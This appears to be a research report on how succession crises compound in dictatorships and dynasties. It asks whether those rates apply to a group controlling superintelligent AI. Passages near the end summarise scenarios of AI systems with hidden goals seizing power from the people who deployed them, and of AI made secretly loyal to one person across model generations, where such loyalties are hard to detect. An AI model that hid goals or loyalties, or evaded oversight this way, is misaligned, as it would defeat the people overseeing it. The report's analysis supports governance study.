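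Strong retired leaders may be most common in regimes that restrain everybody, so simply comparing rulers who have strong retired predecessors with those who don't would be misleading. The three researchers followed each ruler over time and looked at what happened when his most powerful predecessor died. Illness caused about 72 percent of these deaths, and murder or other plots caused less than 7 percent. Rulers had not been gaining power unusually fast before the death, but their power scores rose noticeably afterwards.

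The presence of an average retired leader lowered the ruler's power by 17 percent of a standard deviation in the same year and by about 25 percent over five years. These modest effects were clearest in party-based regimes and practically absent in personalist ones. Where the predecessor had been one standard deviation stronger, the share of ministers whom the ruler had first appointed to the cabinet was 6.6 percentage points lower, which suggests that retired leaders exert their influence mainly through appointments.

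Scores based on mentions in print measure fame as well as power. A ruler who starts a war will appear in more books even if his generals are about to overthrow him. The scores do correlate with other signs of power, such as length of rule and experts' ratings, but the books come mostly from American libraries and may not contain what insiders know.

The check can also fail while the retired leader is alive. Jiang Zemin was 91 and Hu Jintao 75 when China abolished the presidential term limit. The main measure treats a predecessor as equally strong until he dies, so it would miss a decline like Jiang's. The results held under the assumption that influence fades after retirement.

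By a rough calculation, an average strong predecessor raises a ruler's yearly risk of a coup from 5.2% to 6.0%, perhaps because discontented officials can unite behind him. Strict rules may also undermine themselves over time. If they keep a leader weak throughout his time in office, he will also be weak in retirement, and his successor can break the rules more easily. The three researchers attribute Xi's quick rise after 2012 mainly to his predecessor's political weakness.

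### What personal rule does to a party

A leader who stays indefinitely denies his colleagues their chance to lead. If Bruno's chance of leading next falls from 40 percent to zero, second place is again worth only 40 to him, and a 14 percent risk of being attacked is enough to make him strike first. Promotions that depend on the leader's favour also end when he dies, so officials can no longer count on the party to honour them.

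Personal rule also removes the people who could organise a replacement. Khrushchev's colleagues could dismiss him because they held powerful posts and could talk to one another without much fear of arrest. Nobody could dismiss Stalin in his last years. A leader who purges every prominent colleague also leaves the party with fewer candidates whom the others already know and accept.

Some parties have recovered from this. The Soviet party outlasted Stalin by 38 years, and the Chinese party has outlasted Mao by 50 so far. Both restored a form of collective leadership and later managed peaceful handovers. But in each case the surviving leaders first used armed men to arrest some of their rivals, within four months of Stalin's death and within one month of Mao's.

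## How the risk adds up over many successions

A regime that hopes to last for centuries has to survive far more handovers than the Soviet or Chinese party has managed. Even a small risk at each succession becomes large in total. If each one fails with probability $r$, and the outcome of one does not affect the next, the chance of getting through $n$ successions without a failure is

$$(1-r)^n$$

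| Risk per succession | No failure in 10 | No failure in 20 | No failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 8% | 43% | 19% | 0.02% |
| 13% | 25% | 6% | Almost 0% |

The 8 and 13 percent rates match how often dictatorships collapsed after a ruler's natural death in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's two counts. If the risk at each succession is 8 percent, a regime will more likely than not have failed by its ninth succession. At 13 percent this happens by the fifth, and at 1 percent by the 69th. A minister facing a single handover might still accept an 8 or 13 percent risk.

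The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose 20 percent of successions lead to a crisis and a quarter of those crises destroy the regime, so 5 percent of successions destroy it. After ten successions, there is an 89 percent chance that the regime has had at least one crisis, but only a 40 percent chance that it has fallen. A royal house can therefore go through many succession wars and still be on the throne.

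### From successions to years

If reigns last $L$ years on average, a period of $T$ years contains about $T/L$ successions. If each succession fails with probability $r$, the chance of no failure is $(1-r)^{T/L}$. The risk per century therefore depends on the length of reigns as well as on the risk at each succession.

| Average reign | Successions per century | Risk per century if $r$ = 1% | Risk per century if $r$ = 8% |
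|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 10% | 57% |
| 20 years | 5 | 5% | 34% |
| 50 years | 2 | 2% | 15% |

In Smith's Eurasian data, rulers in dynasties with father-to-son succession reigned for about 15 years and other rulers for about 6. With an 8 percent risk at every handover, the first group would face a 43 percent risk per century and the second 75 percent. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of long reigns, because succession crises also shorten reigns. If a king's cousin overthrows him after two years, for example, that lowers the average.

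The table also assumes that $r$ does not depend on how long rulers reign. Doubling the length of reigns lowers the risk per century only if the risk at each handover less than doubles. That risk may at least double when a ruler stays until he is 90, outlives his first heirs and removes anyone capable of replacing him.

### Why democracies can have more succession violence

Democracies change leaders often, so they can have a lower risk of civil war at each succession but a higher risk over a century. Suppose a democracy changes its leader every four years with a 0.5 percent risk of civil war each time, while a monarchy has 25-year reigns and a 2 percent risk at each succession. Over a century, the democracy has 25 successions and a 12 percent chance of at least one civil war, while the monarchy has four successions and an 8 percent chance.

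Cornell and colleagues found this pattern in historical data covering Europe over 1,000 years and the whole world over the last two centuries. Some relatively democratic systems had a higher overall probability of civil war over the succession than some autocracies, mainly because the democracies had more successions. The finding comes from a conference paper, apparently still unpublished, whose abstract doesn't say how large the difference was. It concerns only some types of democracy, so it doesn't show that autocracy is more peaceful in general.

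They also found that successions have become far more frequent, especially in the last 200 years, while total succession violence has risen only slightly, so the average succession must have become much less violent. Some of this change could come from comparing different places, since the older data cover only Europe.

Frequent elections make each succession less dangerous, so a democracy could not make itself safer by holding them less often. A party that loses an election can accept the result partly because it will get another chance in a few years. According to the publisher's description of *The Politics of Succession* on European Sources Online, democracy lowers the stakes of succession through frequent rotation and guarantees against the misuse of power. A country that elected its presidents for life would have fewer successions, but their opponents would have much more reason to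 fight over each one.

### When some regimes are safer than others

So far we have assumed that every regime has the same risk. Suppose instead that half of all regimes have a 1 percent risk at each succession and half have a 20 percent risk. The average is 10.5 percent, but over many successions the results would differ from those of a group in which every regime has a 10.5 percent risk.

| Successions so far | Share of regimes surviving | Share if every regime had a 10.5% risk | Survivors' average risk at the next succession |
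|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 64% | 57% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 51% | 33% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 41% | 11% | 1.3% |

After ten successions, 90 percent of the safe regimes remain but only 11 percent of the fragile ones. The survivors' average risk has fallen to about 3 percent, although no regime has become safer.

If regimes differ in ways that last, applying an average rate ten times will therefore overstate how many fail. The estimate may be even further off for a particular regime. In this example, no regime has a 10.5 percent risk per succession. A founder's regime is equally likely to have a 90 percent or an 11 percent chance of surviving ten successions, and he may not know which until several rulers have died.

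### Why old dynasties look safe

The same sorting makes old dynasties look safe. A family with an 8 percent risk of failure at each succession would still have a 40 percent chance of matching the Capetians' run of eleven successful successions, without having found a better way to transfer power.

Some monarchies did become safer. Kokkonen and Sundell write that most states with other succession rules either switched to primogeniture, as France, England and Sweden did, or disappeared, as Poland and the Byzantine Empire did. Both raised the share of monarchies with primogeniture, but only switching could make an existing kingdom safer. In most of the states that switched, rivals deposed a smaller share of kings under primogeniture than under election, which is evidence that these states did become safer. They may not have learned to do this, however, since some kings had only one son to choose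 from.

Learning could change the long-run arithmetic completely. Suppose that the first succession carries an 8 percent risk and that each success halves the risk at the next, because the elite now have a precedent to follow. The chance of never failing is then

$$0.92 \times 0.96 \times 0.98 \times 0.99 \times \dots \approx 0.85$$

even over an unlimited number of successions. A regime that always runs some risk is therefore not certain to fail eventually, provided that the risk shrinks fast enough. No real regime has come close to halving its risk every time, and a new kind of crisis could make the old precedents useless.

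Dynasties with orderly successions did not always outlast the others, either. Where the cavalry armies that Smith studied were strong, a dynasty could last long more because of its army or its distance from the steppe than because of how it chose its rulers.

A long record may also be a poor guide to the future if institutions fail to adapt. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion (2014) that each crisis a country survives should raise our estimate of its resilience, unless it is becoming less resilient faster than our estimate rises. His example is China's Qing dynasty, which subdued southern China and conquered the horse nomads of Central Asia but collapsed when it faced industrialised sea powers.

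The two effects can easily mislead when they occur together. Suppose every regime's risk in the mixed group above doubles over ten successions, from 1 to 2 percent for the safe regimes and from 20 to 40 percent for the fragile ones. The survivors' average risk still falls from 10.5 percent to about 3.3 percent, because so few fragile regimes are left. A historian who looked only at the average would conclude that regimes become safer with age, even though each one's risk had doubled.

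### How long empires lasted

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, examined 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600 and found that their rate of collapse did not depend on their age. If the risk is constant, the share of empires that last at least $t$ years is

$$P(T \geq t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average lifetime, about 220 years in his data. This is the compounding formula again, with time running continuously instead of in successions. It implies a 37 percent risk of collapse per century, whether the empire is 20 or 200 years old.

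Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the test with 168 empires and also found a good fit, with a longer average lifetime of 298 years. If the risk is constant, the standard deviation should equal the average and the median should be about 207 years. The actual standard deviation was 310 years and the median was 210. Ciliberti notes that a good fit does not prove that the risk was constant. He also estimated the average from the same lifetimes he used in the test, which makes a standard test too lenient.

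If reigns averaged 15 years, these lifetimes would mean that about 5 to 7 percent of reigns ended when the empire did. Foreign enemies destroyed many empires, so the share of successions that destroyed one must have been smaller. That share is a poor measure of how common succession crises were, since most of them left the empire standing.

The main evidence against constant risk comes from *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. The data include 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Resilience reports that a second database gave a similar result. Possible causes include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that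 enrich the elite at everyone else's expense.

The increase is more striking because states surely differed in strength. As the weakest states disappear, the average risk among the rest should fall, as it did in the mixed group. For the average to rise instead, the risk within individual states must have risen enough to outweigh this effect. Even Arbesman's flat rate would suggest that individual empires became more likely to fall as they aged, if they differed much in strength.

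A constant rate can also hide opposite trends within individual reigns. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years. However long they had already reigned, half were gone ten years later. Emperors still aged, so perhaps new emperors were in more danger from rivals and old ones from disease.

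### What counts as the end of a state

These results depend heavily on how scholars date the end of a state. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) covers more than 440 states. He warns that an "end" may be a complete collapse, a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or only the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. A change of dynasty is a failed succession for the ruling family, but many officials and most peasants may have noticed little difference.

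In Ciliberti's data, the Roman Empire and the Byzantine Empire are two states that each lasted just over a thousand years, but every Chinese dynasty is a separate state. The data also include Elam, in what is now Iran, at around 2,000 years, and the Republic of Venice at just over 1,000. Kemp leaves out Elam and the Venetian Empire because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Leaving out the longest-lived states makes the risk for very old states look higher, so choices like these could explain part of the disagreement over whether risk rises with age.

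Results for Chinese dynasties are especially contradictory. Kemp reports a study of 22 dynasties whose lifetimes followed a power law, meaning the risk falls as a dynasty ages. But Washington State University describes an upper limit of around 300 years over the past two millennia, which would mean the risk rises sharply in old age. With only 22 dynasties, one or two cases can decide which pattern fits. The Han, for example, ruled for about 400 years in total, but a usurper interrupted their rule, and many historians divide them into two dynasties.

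For premodern states as a whole, risk seems to have risen during the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. Constant risk is a reasonable approximation, and the evidence for a steady fall is weak. None of these studies measured the risk at a state's first, fifth or twentieth succession, so they test the compounding formula only indirectly.

European dynasties come closer to the question, since a dynasty ends when its family loses the throne. In their book with Møller, Kokkonen and Sundell found that dynasties lasted longer under primogeniture in a sample of 27 monarchies, even though the Church's marriage rules, which encouraged primogeniture, also made families more likely to die out. But some of the link may be reverse causation, since a family that lost the throne after two reigns had little time to establish primogeniture.

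The risk follows other patterns in modern regimes. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, finds that in many countries the risk of regime change was high at first, then flat, then rose again. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes from 1789 to 2016 and finds that breakdowns came in cycles. Low income, poor growth and intermediate levels of democracy made a breakdown more likely.

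These cycles undermine the assumption that successions are independent. Suppose half of all centuries are calm, with a 1 percent risk at each handover, and half are turbulent, with a 15 percent risk. A regime with five successions per century has a 95 percent chance of surviving a calm century but only a 44 percent chance of surviving a turbulent one. A family that came to power in a calm century could complete five peaceful successions and learn almost nothing about its chances in the next century.

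## Whether the historical rates apply to a family or clique holding superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field, does not exist yet, so nobody can count how often its holders lose power. The closest substitute is the historical record of how often kings and dictators lost power.

1. The people who control the AI will die, or somebody will replace them.
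2. Control will then pass to people who can dispute who should have it.
3. Those people will have the means to fight.
4. The risk of a succession crisis therefore returns with every handover and accumulates.

People who doubt that human control of such AI would stay stable can use this argument to predict that its holders will eventually fight over it, with far worse weapons than Shah Jahan's sons had. People who doubt that this control would stay benign can add that a well-meaning founder can't guarantee well-meaning heirs, citing Commodus, who succeeded Marcus Aurelius in Rome. The argument also offers some comfort to people who fear permanent tyranny, because it implies that any tyranny would eventually end.

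*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that the historical rates would apply to rulers who hold superintelligent AI. Past rulers couldn't control the distant future, he writes, because they died, couldn't precisely determine the next generation's values, and couldn't set up institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work humans can, might remove all three limits. The historical rates of deposition and civil war all come from rulers who faced these limits.

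### Rulers who do not age

The average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55, Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life*. Medical progress is one of three explanations he considers. In 2016, 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz.

MacAskill thinks that AGI could speed up research so much that rulers might stop ageing or copy their minds onto computers. The economist Bryan Caplan once estimated an 80 percent chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. The futurist Anders Sandberg disagrees in an interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He fitted a Cox model to data on political leaders and estimated that not ageing would add only four years, on average, to the roughly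 12 that authoritarian rulers last. He explained that few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the powerful people around them, who may eventually get tired of waiting.

If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, these averages would imply a risk of 1/12 (8.3 percent) for ordinary dictators and 1/16 (6.3 percent) for ageless ones. Ageing would then account for only a quarter of the risk, so longer lives alone would leave most of the historical risk of deposition in place.

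Agelessness raises the chance of a very long reign by more than the average suggests. With the same constant risks, an ordinary dictator has about a 1.6 percent chance of ruling for 50 years and an ageless one about 4.4 percent. The ageless dictator's chance of ruling for 100 years is only 0.2 percent, but that is eight times the ordinary dictator's.

Some rulers may also be far more secure than the average. Suppose that two in every hundred dictators held power so firmly that only death could remove them. In the records, they would look like others who ruled for 40 years by luck. If they stopped ageing, they might rule for centuries, and no model fitted to rulers who aged and died could have identified them beforehand. Sandberg's data also come entirely from dictators who needed human guards and generals.

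An ageless ruler could still die in an accident. If the risk were one in 1,000 per year, he would have about a 10 percent chance of dying within a century. If 8 percent of such deaths brought down the regime, accidents would destroy fewer than one regime in 100 per century. With rulers who reign for 20 years each, the same 8 percent risk at every handover would destroy 34 percent of regimes per century. Longer lives therefore greatly reduce the danger from handovers, and impatient rivals become the more important danger.

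### Heirs who cannot outlive the ruler

Tullock expected sons to wait because they would probably outlive their fathers. If neither father nor son ages, the son no longer has this reason to wait. The heir's inequality compared the years he would gain from a coup with the years he would have left after the ruler's natural death, so it has to be rewritten for this case.

Each year, the ruler has a chance $m$ of dying or losing power to somebody other than the heir, and the heir has a chance $h$ of dying or losing his position. A year as heir is worth $v$ times as much as a year as ruler. As before, $p$ is the chance that a coup succeeds, and $q$ is the chance that the heir takes the throne if he outlasts the ruler.

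An heir who waits can expect $1/(m+h)$ years before something happens to one of the two men. With probability $m/(m+h)$ it happens to the ruler first. The heir, if he then inherits, can expect $1/h$ years in power. A successful coup would also give him $1/h$ years in power, and a failed one gives him nothing. He strikes if

$$\frac{p}{h} > \frac{v}{m+h} + q \times \frac{m}{m+h} \times \frac{1}{h}$$

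or, after multiplying by $h$, if

$$p > \frac{vh + qm}{m+h}$$

The table shows how good the odds of a coup must be before an heir should attempt one, if $q = 0.9$.

| | Waiting years are worth nothing to him | Waiting years are worth half as much as ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing ruler with 15 years left, son with 45 | 60% | 77% |
| Neither ages, and both face equal risks | 45% | 70% |
| Neither ages, and the ruler's risk is a tenth of the heir's | 8% | 54% |
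| The ruler never dies or loses power | 0% | 50% |

Heirs become less patient as rulers become more secure. In the last row, the inequality reduces to $p > v$, so the heir compares his chance of winning with how much he enjoys being heir. An heir who cares mainly about the next few decades makes nearly the same comparison, even if the ruler might die someday.

A very comfortable heir may still wait, because he would lose centuries of pleasant life if a coup failed. An ageless ruler should therefore treat his relatives well. He also has less need to name an heir, since he doesn't expect to die. If he names none and an accident kills him, his followers face the coordination problem unprepared.

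The ruler might also try to change what his heir wants, which no medieval king could do to solve the crown-prince problem. MacAskill expects that people will be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences, and he imagines an extremist who makes his loyalty to a party irrevocable. A ruler could demand the same irrevocable loyalty from his heir, though somebody would have to check that the change had worked.

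### A transfer that the AI enforces

Even when a ruler dies, perhaps nobody could dispute the succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions built on AGI could preserve a set of goals indefinitely. They call a feature of society "locked in" once most of the earlier uncertainty about its long-run form is gone.

In MacAskill's summary of how this could work, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. Either this AGI runs the country, or engineers design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in unclear cases. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single attack can destroy it. As the working systems learn and change, officials reload the original version to check that the newer ones still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this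 to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

His argument is about constitutions in general, but it also applies to succession. A king could seldom protect his heir without also giving him power he could use against the king. An AI that obeyed the ruler until his death and the heir from then on could protect the heir without giving him that power. In Zhou's model, it could bring the heir's own power, $S$, close to 0 and his legal protection, $w$, close to 1, so the heir would be almost certain to inherit but almost unable to overthrow the ruler. This would solve both the crown-prince problem and the coordination problem, which no human arrangement has reliably done.

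But the rule's effect depends on whether the ruler can change it. If the AI obeys him in everything, he can replace his heir whenever he likes, as the Kangxi Emperor did, and the heir's prospects depend on his favour. If the AI enforces the rule even against him, he has given up part of his power. China abolished its presidential term limit once its leader wanted it gone, and someone ruthless enough to seize sole control of superintelligent AI seems unlikely to accept a stricter limit. He might compromise by having the AI delay any change of heir for ten years, which would at least prevent a faction from rewriting the succession at his deathbed.

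The rule could also fail to identify an heir. Portugal's royal house ran out of undisputed candidates, and a list of ten successors would run out if one explosion killed them all. A harder case is a ruler who makes two copies of his mind and then dies, because the rule may not determine which copy inherits. An AI judge could still give an answer that everyone had to obey, so gaps in the rule might produce resentment instead of war.

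A failure of the AI itself would be more serious. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people might stage a coup with AI systems that secretly have goals of their own. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power from the people who had used them. We can't estimate how likely that is from data on kings or dictators, because the new rulers would not be human.

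If an AI were about to fix the order of succession permanently, the people left out would have one last chance to resist, whereas a medieval noble who disliked the heir could hope for better luck at the next succession. The risk of a crisis might therefore be higher than the historical rates when the founders choose the rule, and lower at each later handover.

### Power without soldiers or officials

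Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators today depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need officials. AI systems loyal to one person or a small group could replace them. In one of their scenarios, military leaders buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which takes priority, so some robots would carry out illegal orders.

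Nearly every deposition in the historical record needed people who could refuse orders or switch sides, like Galba's guards or Mubarak's generals. If a ruler's guards were machines that obeyed only him, they could not do either. The rates at which rivals deposed kings, or dictators fell to coups, would then be far too high as estimates of his own risk.

The historical rates may be too low for the years before automation is complete. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to take time, and they note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A general who commanded the first thousand fighting robots might need very few human allies. Human rivals would still have something to fight for during the transition, and some of them would find a coup easier than any general has before.

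People could also fight for control of the AI without an army. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which would eventually control military equipment. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of such "sleeper agents", which hide their real goals until they can act on them.

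An heir, a security chief or an engineer could try the same thing against a ruler. Human conspirators risk being betrayed by one another, but an engineer who alters the AI by himself doesn't face that risk.

The ruler could use other AI systems to look for hidden loyalties in his AI. Davidson and colleagues think these could be very difficult to detect, especially if the people who build the AI have much better technology than those who inspect it. A ruler who doesn't understand the system would depend on a few technicians, much as Roman emperors depended on the commanders of the Guard. He could have AI do the technicians' work too, but somebody would have to install and test the first system he trusted.

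### Does the risk still add up?

MacAskill rejects the assumption that each new period brings the same danger as the last. In a scenario he calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders can at first secure their power for only ten years, but they use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

If he is right, the regime is much more likely to last. Suppose that each of these lengthening periods carries a 5 percent risk of failure. The first seven cover 1,270 years, and the regime has a 70 percent chance of surviving all of them. If the risk were instead 5 percent in every decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about 0.15 percent.

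The regime would still fall eventually if the risk per period never shrank. Its chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, would be 42 percent. If each period also carried half the risk of the one before, its chance of never falling would be about 90 percent. To rule indefinitely, leaders would therefore have to become safer faster than new threats appear.

MacAskill gives several reasons why the risk of such a regime ending might fall over time. Inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. Superintelligent advisers would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Historical states don't offer much support for this, since their risk of ending seems to have risen during their first two centuries. But those states all had neighbours, and their rulers couldn't forecast trouble as well as superintelligent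 advisers could.

The historical rates seem to apply better to the regime's early years than to its later ones. Roman emperors were most likely to die violently soon after taking power, and a group that had just gained control of superintelligent AI would have made enemies before its defences were complete. A crisis in that period could end the regime within its first ten years.

### Three kinds of holder

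The historical rates differ so much between kinds of regime that it matters who holds the AI. The last two columns of this table are inferences from the historical record and from the technologies that MacAskill and Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Who holds the AI | Nearest historical cases | Historical rate | What could lower the risk | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Highly personalised dictatorships | 22% fell when the ruler died naturally | AI that follows his instructions after his death | No officials to agree on a successor |
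| A clique | Military juntas and party leaderships | Average life of 9 years for military regimes and 23 for single-party regimes | Orders that need several members' consent | Members no longer need each other |
| A family | Hereditary monarchies | Rivals deposed 16% of kings under primogeniture and 57% under agnatic seniority | No nobles or guards to support a claimant | Heirs who can't expect to outlive the ruler |

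#### One person

A ruler who alone holds superintelligent AI may be much safer in office than any past dictator, because the elite can't remove him. But his death could be more dangerous than a past dictator's, because if AI has replaced the officials who would normally agree on a new leader, nobody will have both the motive and the power to choose one.

Hobbes described subjects who could act together only through their king. That would be truer of a state in which every soldier and official was an AI waiting for one man's orders than it was of any monarchy. The 22 percent failure rate would probably be too low for such a state if the AIs had no instructions for what to do once he was gone, but it could be far too high if they had clear instructions and followed them.

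The holder might instead try to hand power to copies of himself. MacAskill imagines that Stalin copied his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

Copies of Stalin might not get along. If he mainly wanted the Soviet Union to be communist, they would share that goal, but if he mainly wanted to be in charge, each copy would want to rule and would face rivals who were equally able, suspicious and old. A ruler could avoid this by building successors that share his goals but not his ambition. He would have to separate the two and accept that the successors weren't really him.

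#### A clique

The members of a clique face the same problem as the generals Aldo and Bruno, except that second place may be worth less to them. Bruno valued second place at 40, partly because a ruler needs generals and has to reward them. Davidson and colleagues point out that the leader of a successful coup could later replace even his closest allies with AI. If that lowers the value of second place to 20, Bruno does better by attacking first, which is worth 30 to him, even if he is sure that Aldo does not plan to attack.

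A clique could try to prevent this by designing the AI to refuse important orders unless enough members approve. If a clique has five members and all five must agree, no group of them can use the AI to get rid of a colleague. But any member can then block any important order, and if one member dies or becomes incapable, no important order can be approved. If each member has a 1 percent chance per year of dying or becoming incapable, the chance that all five can still give orders after 20 years is only 37 percent.

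If three of the five are enough, the chance that fewer than three remain after 20 years is about 5 percent. But any three members can then shut out the other two, and those three would have reason to worry that two of them would do the same to the third. Something similar happened among Stalin's heirs, who first combined against Beria and then split between Malenkov and Khrushchev.

In either design, the clique must decide who inherits a dead member's vote. One vote out of five carries less power than a throne, so each succession should cause less trouble, but there are five times as many successions. Ruling parties have handled this kind of turnover better than juntas, which is a reason to expect a clique with settled rules for admitting new members to last longer than one without. The parties' average of 23 years is a poor forecast for a clique, though, because an AI that enforced the clique's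 rules could make them much harder to break than a party charter.

Some of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues recommend are designed to keep power divided. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI companies to share their systems' capabilities with several independent groups. These measures are meant to protect democracies, but similar ones inside a ruling clique would have the costs and benefits that Meng and her co-authors found in power-sharing generally, because members with enough power to resist a betrayal could also start a fight.

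#### A family

Kings under primogeniture were fairly safe, probably in part because of the age gap between father and son. That gap would matter much less in a ruling family whose members had stopped ageing. A son of 200 with a father of 230 would be in much the same position as a medieval king's brother, so the record of agnatic seniority may be a better guide for such a family than the record of primogeniture.

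The table's two percentages for monarchies describe reigns of ordinary length, so they can't be applied directly to a reign of a thousand years. The rate per year is more useful. Under primogeniture it was about 0.7 depositions per 100 ruler-years, and at that rate a ruler would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, he would need a yearly risk about a tenth as large. Better inheritance rules have never reduced the risk that far, but AI guards might.

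Other family patterns would probably weaken. Kings with professional armies already had less need of their male relatives' protection, and a ruler with AI would need it even less. Those relatives would still be claimants, and an ageless ruler could keep having children for centuries without needing any of them to succeed him, so most claimants would have almost no chance of ruling peacefully.

These relatives would be much less dangerous than Ottoman princes if they had no access to the AI. Ottoman princes were a threat because the Janissaries could depose a sultan and replace him with a boy from the palace, which robots that the ruler controlled would not do. The greatest threat would come from relatives the ruler trusted with the AI, perhaps because he trusted his engineers even less.

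#### Rivals from outside

All three kinds of holder might also face foreign governments or other groups with their own AI. Even if an AI settled the succession perfectly at home, a foreign ruler wouldn't have to accept its decision, just as foreign rulers didn't have to accept an heir chosen by primogeniture.

Davidson and colleagues think that very fast progress in AI could let the leading country dominate all the others, which would remove the danger from foreign rivals. MacAskill adds that even without a dominant power, borders could become permanent if defence became much easier than attack. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes how AGI could greatly strengthen state surveillance and control, but could also weaken governments relative to private groups that have AGI. If governments were weakened in this way, a ruling family might have more outside rivals than any medieval dynasty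 did.

### When a succession ends a tyranny

People who live under a tyrant may not want a smooth succession, though this report has so far counted one as a success. In a chapter on totalitarianism for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, extracted in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. He asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was merely lucky.

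Caplan argues that a totalitarian state needs leaders who still believe in the system after its founder has gone. If freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore concludes that, among new technologies, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". He also fears a world government, because it would leave no freer countries for comparison.

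In the chapter, as quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan put the probability of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rates the risk much lower, but agrees that technology could make such a regime more durable. Caplan's argument isn't specifically about AI, and 80,000 Hours introduced him in an interview as sceptical that AI will bring extreme and rapid change. A person can accept either his view of succession or his view of AI without accepting the other.

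The record of dictators' deaths supports him only in part, because most regimes outlived their dictators. But a regime can survive and still become much less harmful, as China's did after Mao. The change of ruler mattered more to most Chinese people than the regime's survival, and it would not have happened if Mao had been ageless.

There is also some reason to expect a tyrant's successor to be milder. In an exchange in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, one participant argues that a founder gets rid of anyone almost as ruthless as himself, so only gentler people are left when he dies. Family dynasties like North Korea's may be an exception, because the founder can pick and train an equally brutal heir, though another participant questions whether kinship helps with that. Even without a purge, the most extreme ruler in a series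 will usually have a less extreme successor, just as very tall fathers tend to have somewhat shorter sons.

If AI removed succession, the character of the first holder would matter a great deal. MacAskill expects that people who become global dictators would be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Such a ruler might later give up power or reconsider his values, but nobody could force him to hear an opposing argument. MacAskill also thinks that a future dictator could design the beings he rules to support him, and would then not need to watch or frighten them.

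More successions can also make things worse, because once the tools for permanent rule exist, each handover is another chance for the wrong person to use them. Suppose every new ruler has a 5 percent chance of being a tyrant who would abolish succession and stay for ever. Over 20 handovers, the chance of getting at least one such tyrant is 64 percent. A founder who doesn't age could avoid those handovers by staying in power, but everyone would have to be right that the founder is decent.

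Sandberg proposes term limits for people who could otherwise keep a job for centuries. Mexico's presidents changed every six years for decades without a coup, so regular turnover doesn't have to bring a succession crisis. An AI that enforced the limit would also stop a tyrant from abolishing the limit, as long as no president could reprogram the AI alone. But the founders would have to build that AI while they still had the power to exempt themselves.
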